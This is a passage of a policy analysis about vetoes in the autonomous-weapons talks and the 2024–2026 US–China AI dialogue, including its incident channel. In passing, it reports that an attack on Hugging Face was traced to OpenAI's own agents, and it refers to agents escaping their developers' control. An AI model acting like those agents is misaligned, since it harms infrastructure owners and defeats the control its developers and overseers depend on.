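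By blocking a protocol, Russia prevents it from setting a standard by which everyone could judge Russian conduct in Ukraine. Russia could have declined to join, since each protocol binds only the states that accept it. But a protocol with a hundred members would still have set that standard, much as the Ottawa Convention created a stigma around landmines that also affects countries outside it.

A state with a veto can therefore avoid the choice described in the invented example. Russia can keep its own burden near zero however large the danger, *D*, becomes, so it never has a reason to leave. The other members lose out, because their benefit from the talks, *r*, also stays close to zero. The same pattern appeared in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia used the same rule and the others eventually adopted their controls outside the arrangement.

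Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may also move negotiations outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process modeled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Governments negotiated both treaties outside the convention, where opponents could not veto them. A process open to all states would also help the roughly one third of UN members that do not belong to the convention. On the last day of the Geneva talks, Egypt protested loudly against the exclusion of some of these states.

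The countries most likely to use autonomous weapons would probably stay out of a treaty on them, which would then depend on stigma to influence those countries. Russia's neighbours would be in the same position as with landmines, bound by a treaty that Russia had not joined. Poland, which left the Ottawa Convention, abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

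## The United States–China dialogue on AI

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. On 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and discussed keeping AI under human control. The nationalist retrenchment hypothesis would not predict such talks between the two leading AI powers just after the danger had grown. Wilkinson and colleagues, who expect crises to bring states together, could explain them more easily, but only if the danger led the two governments to resume talks.

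Some of what the two governments are said to have agreed is known from only one of them:

| Date | Understanding | Who put it on record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI in Geneva | Both, in separate accounts |
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both, in separate accounts |
| May 2026 | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry |
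| September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Both, in nearly identical words |
| September 2026 | Both will call the technology "super intelligence" | White House; China did not confirm it |
| November 2026 | The two sides will exchange practices for testing models | US Treasury secretary, as an expectation |
| November 2026 | Humans must take part in military decisions | US Treasury secretary, on television |

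### Geneva, Lima and a gap of 28 months

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to China-US Focus (2024), the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, though both governments said they were satisfied with the exchange. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, called the results modest.

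Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the two delegations, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI safety and national security. Beijing could therefore consider a meeting successful even if it settled no technical questions.

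In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. According to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), the Chinese press release pointed to a second round of AI talks. That round did not take place before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi agreed on one limit when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Brookings treats such parallel restraint, in which each side declares and observes the same limit without a treaty, as a possible model for later understandings.

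The Lima statement on nuclear weapons required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide whether to use them. It also did not cover AI that might sort radar data or recommend targets before a leader decides. In December 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on human control over nuclear command systems. The vote does not show that the United States had dropped the Lima understanding, because the resolution was a different text in a forum that the Trump administration distrusts.

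After Geneva, the two governments held no official talks devoted to AI for 28 months. Neither announced that it was leaving the dialogue, but they let it lapse, first in Biden's last months and then through the trade war of 2025. Models became far more capable over the same period, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim that growing danger brings rivals together.

### The September agreement

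Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's State Council published the foreign ministry's announcement that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Both countries were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs might misuse the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

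The AI talks were part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York to discuss tariffs and other economic matters. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, ends its account of that day with a single sentence about AI. China's commerce ministry later said that the two men had set up the AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism and had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Some reports of the American position instead describe the November talks as the first.

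Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers AI in three sentences under item seven. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

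The White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, has almost the same wording. This is the best-documented commitment in the whole sequence. The main difference is the name. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China's foreign ministry kept "AI" in its own list and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

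### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the talks should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

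The testing exchange would go beyond the September texts, which do not mention testing. But Bessent presented it as something he expected, and China has made no matching statement.

Nine days later, Trump and Xi met on the sidelines of the APEC summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI so that it always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's account, cited in Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout. The American government had not published one by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

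Bessent made a more specific claim in a CNBC interview. According to Rediff (2026), he said the two leaders wanted people to "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Even at face value, Bessent's words describe two different limits. A requirement for human involvement in *any* military decision would cover a drone choosing one vehicle to hit. A ban on autonomy in *major* actions would not, though it might cover a missile strike on a city. "Involvement" could also mean approving each strike, or approving the mission hours earlier and then watching a screen. The parties to the weapons convention have argued over these distinctions for years.

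Xi's published words are consistent with Bessent's account but do not confirm it, because human control of AI in general is a less specific idea than human participation in military decisions. The American delegation at the weapons talks in Geneva said that the two leaders had *discussed* human control over autonomous weapons, but it still opposed a binding treaty. The safest reading is that Trump and Xi talked about the subject and that neither objected to the principle. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is much firmer evidence of agreement, because both governments put it in writing.

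### What brought the two sides back

Trade diplomacy largely set the timetable for the AI dialogue. At a state dinner on 14 May 2026, Trump invited Xi to Washington for 24 September, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) forecast four meetings between them that year. The AI talks in September and the exchange planned for November were timed around those meetings.

The agreement to hold a dialogue also came before the summer's AI incidents. On 21 July Reuters reported that the talks would take place before Xi's visit, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents the day before. But the leaders had decided on the talks in May, so the attack cannot have prompted them.

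The long gap supports the same explanation, because the dialogue stopped while relations were bad and resumed once the two sides had agreed a trade truce, although AI advanced throughout. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, the trade teams took over coordination on AI because they already met often and had a stable channel. The analysis predicts that the dialogue will therefore lean towards trade-related subjects such as export controls.

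Chinese commentators had another explanation in July, according to Asia Times (2026). They said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing ground after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. But the leaders had agreed on the dialogue two months before the signing.

Danger probably influenced what the two sides discussed more than whether they met. China's May announcement mentioned a dialogue but no incident channel, which appeared in the September texts, after the summer's break-ins. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread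 of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. His mention of uncontrollable agents nearly describes the attack on Hugging Face, although neither government's September text refers to that attack.

Others drew the connection openly. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, a university institute in Beijing, cited the attack as a reason that sustained communication had become more important. This was academic commentary, not a statement by the Chinese government. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, linked the talks to the rapid progress of the most advanced models, but this was the reporter's framing, not a reason given by an official.

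There is a better case that the risk measurements of spring 2026 influenced the May decision, since METR and the UK AI Security Institute published theirs that month. Officials on both sides were already worried about misuse. But the leaders met mainly to discuss trade, Taiwan and Iran, and an AI dialogue was easy to add to a summit whose hosts wanted results to announce.

### What the channel commits each side to do

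Each government has promised in writing to hold one more exchange of views and to help set up a channel. The September texts do not define "incident" or say how quickly one side must tell the other about one, who would send the message or what it would contain. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it.

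Neither of the summer's incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and the one involving Australian Medicare, harmed China directly, so the United States probably would not have alerted Beijing to either. An agreement to report any case in which an agent escaped its developer's control would cover both incidents. Under the American proposal to report threats to national security, each government would decide for itself whether an incident qualified.

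The channel also has no verification. Even so, it could reduce the risk that a government mistakes a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, a danger that a Chinese expert raised in the newsletter AI Safety in China. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of every 100 AI intrusions from the other country are accidents and 20 are deliberate. The other government sends an alert after 90 per cent of accidents but only 30 per cent of attacks, because lying is risky. It then sends 78 alerts, 6 of which cover up attacks. A government that receives an alert can lower its estimate of the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, and one that receives none should raise it to about 64 per cent.

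If attackers can lie safely, they will send a false alert as often as an honest government sends a true one. The chance of an attack is then 20 per cent whether or not an alert arrives, so the channel carries no information. Inspections, shared logs or a record of honest reporting would make lying riskier. Neither government has agreed to inspections or shared logs, and a record takes years to build.

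Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that approval by the two leaders will create "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies that can test models and define thresholds take part. The September texts give no role to any testing body, and the two men in charge are trade negotiators. The exchange on testing that Bessent described would need people like those at CAISI, the American testing centre.

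Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. According to the paper, such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. But China called off the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

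There is no clear evidence that anyone has used the AI channel. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention an alert, though governments might keep one secret. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November or whether the leaders' conversation took its place.

### Talking without slowing down

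Trump agreed to the dialogue but rejected almost every stronger form of cooperation. Before Xi arrived, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the summit, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying that a country in the lead does not "open it up". A week later, he rejected calls for joint work on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, though he conceded that AI had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

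His officials took the same position. Bessent said on 8 September, twelve days before leading the AI talks in New York, that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The same day, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting huge numbers of answers from American models. After the summit, Kratsios repeated his warning about a drift towards global governance.

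Beijing used more cautious language but did not offer to slow down either. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* found no sign of an agreement on pace. The claim that China wants to leave things as they are comes from Trump, and China's summit statements neither confirm nor contradict it. Its foreign ministry speaks of promoting AI development and improving its governance together. A government that wanted to slow down would also face the problem of the two armies in the earlier example, since it would lose ground if its rival did not follow.

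Trump's position is less contradictory than it looks because the fears about control that drive American opposition to UN governance hardly arise in a dialogue between two countries. It has no majority that can outvote the United States and no secretariat that can inspect it. In terms of the earlier invented example, the dialogue's burden, *c*, is close to zero, and so is the share of the damage it removes, *r*, until the channel works. The September agreement is therefore weak evidence that danger is driving the two powers towards real restraint, much as the New Delhi declaration was weak evidence of this for its signatories.

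The dialogue is still evidence against the idea that states are retreating into isolation. The United States made its first commitment on AI incidents to China, its main rival, in September 2026, two months after the worst incident so far. Within days of that commitment, it asked American developers to keep their new models from testers in Britain, its closest partner.

The two governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the UN at the centre, according to Yeni Safak. Kratsios accepts the dialogue only if it does not lead to global AI governance. A similar disagreement weakened the 2024 Geneva talks.

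The link to trade gives the dialogue regular meetings but also exposes it to trade disputes. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China threatened to retaliate. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses, Bessent and He Lifeng may stop meeting, and the AI dialogue could lapse a second time without either government announcing its withdrawal.
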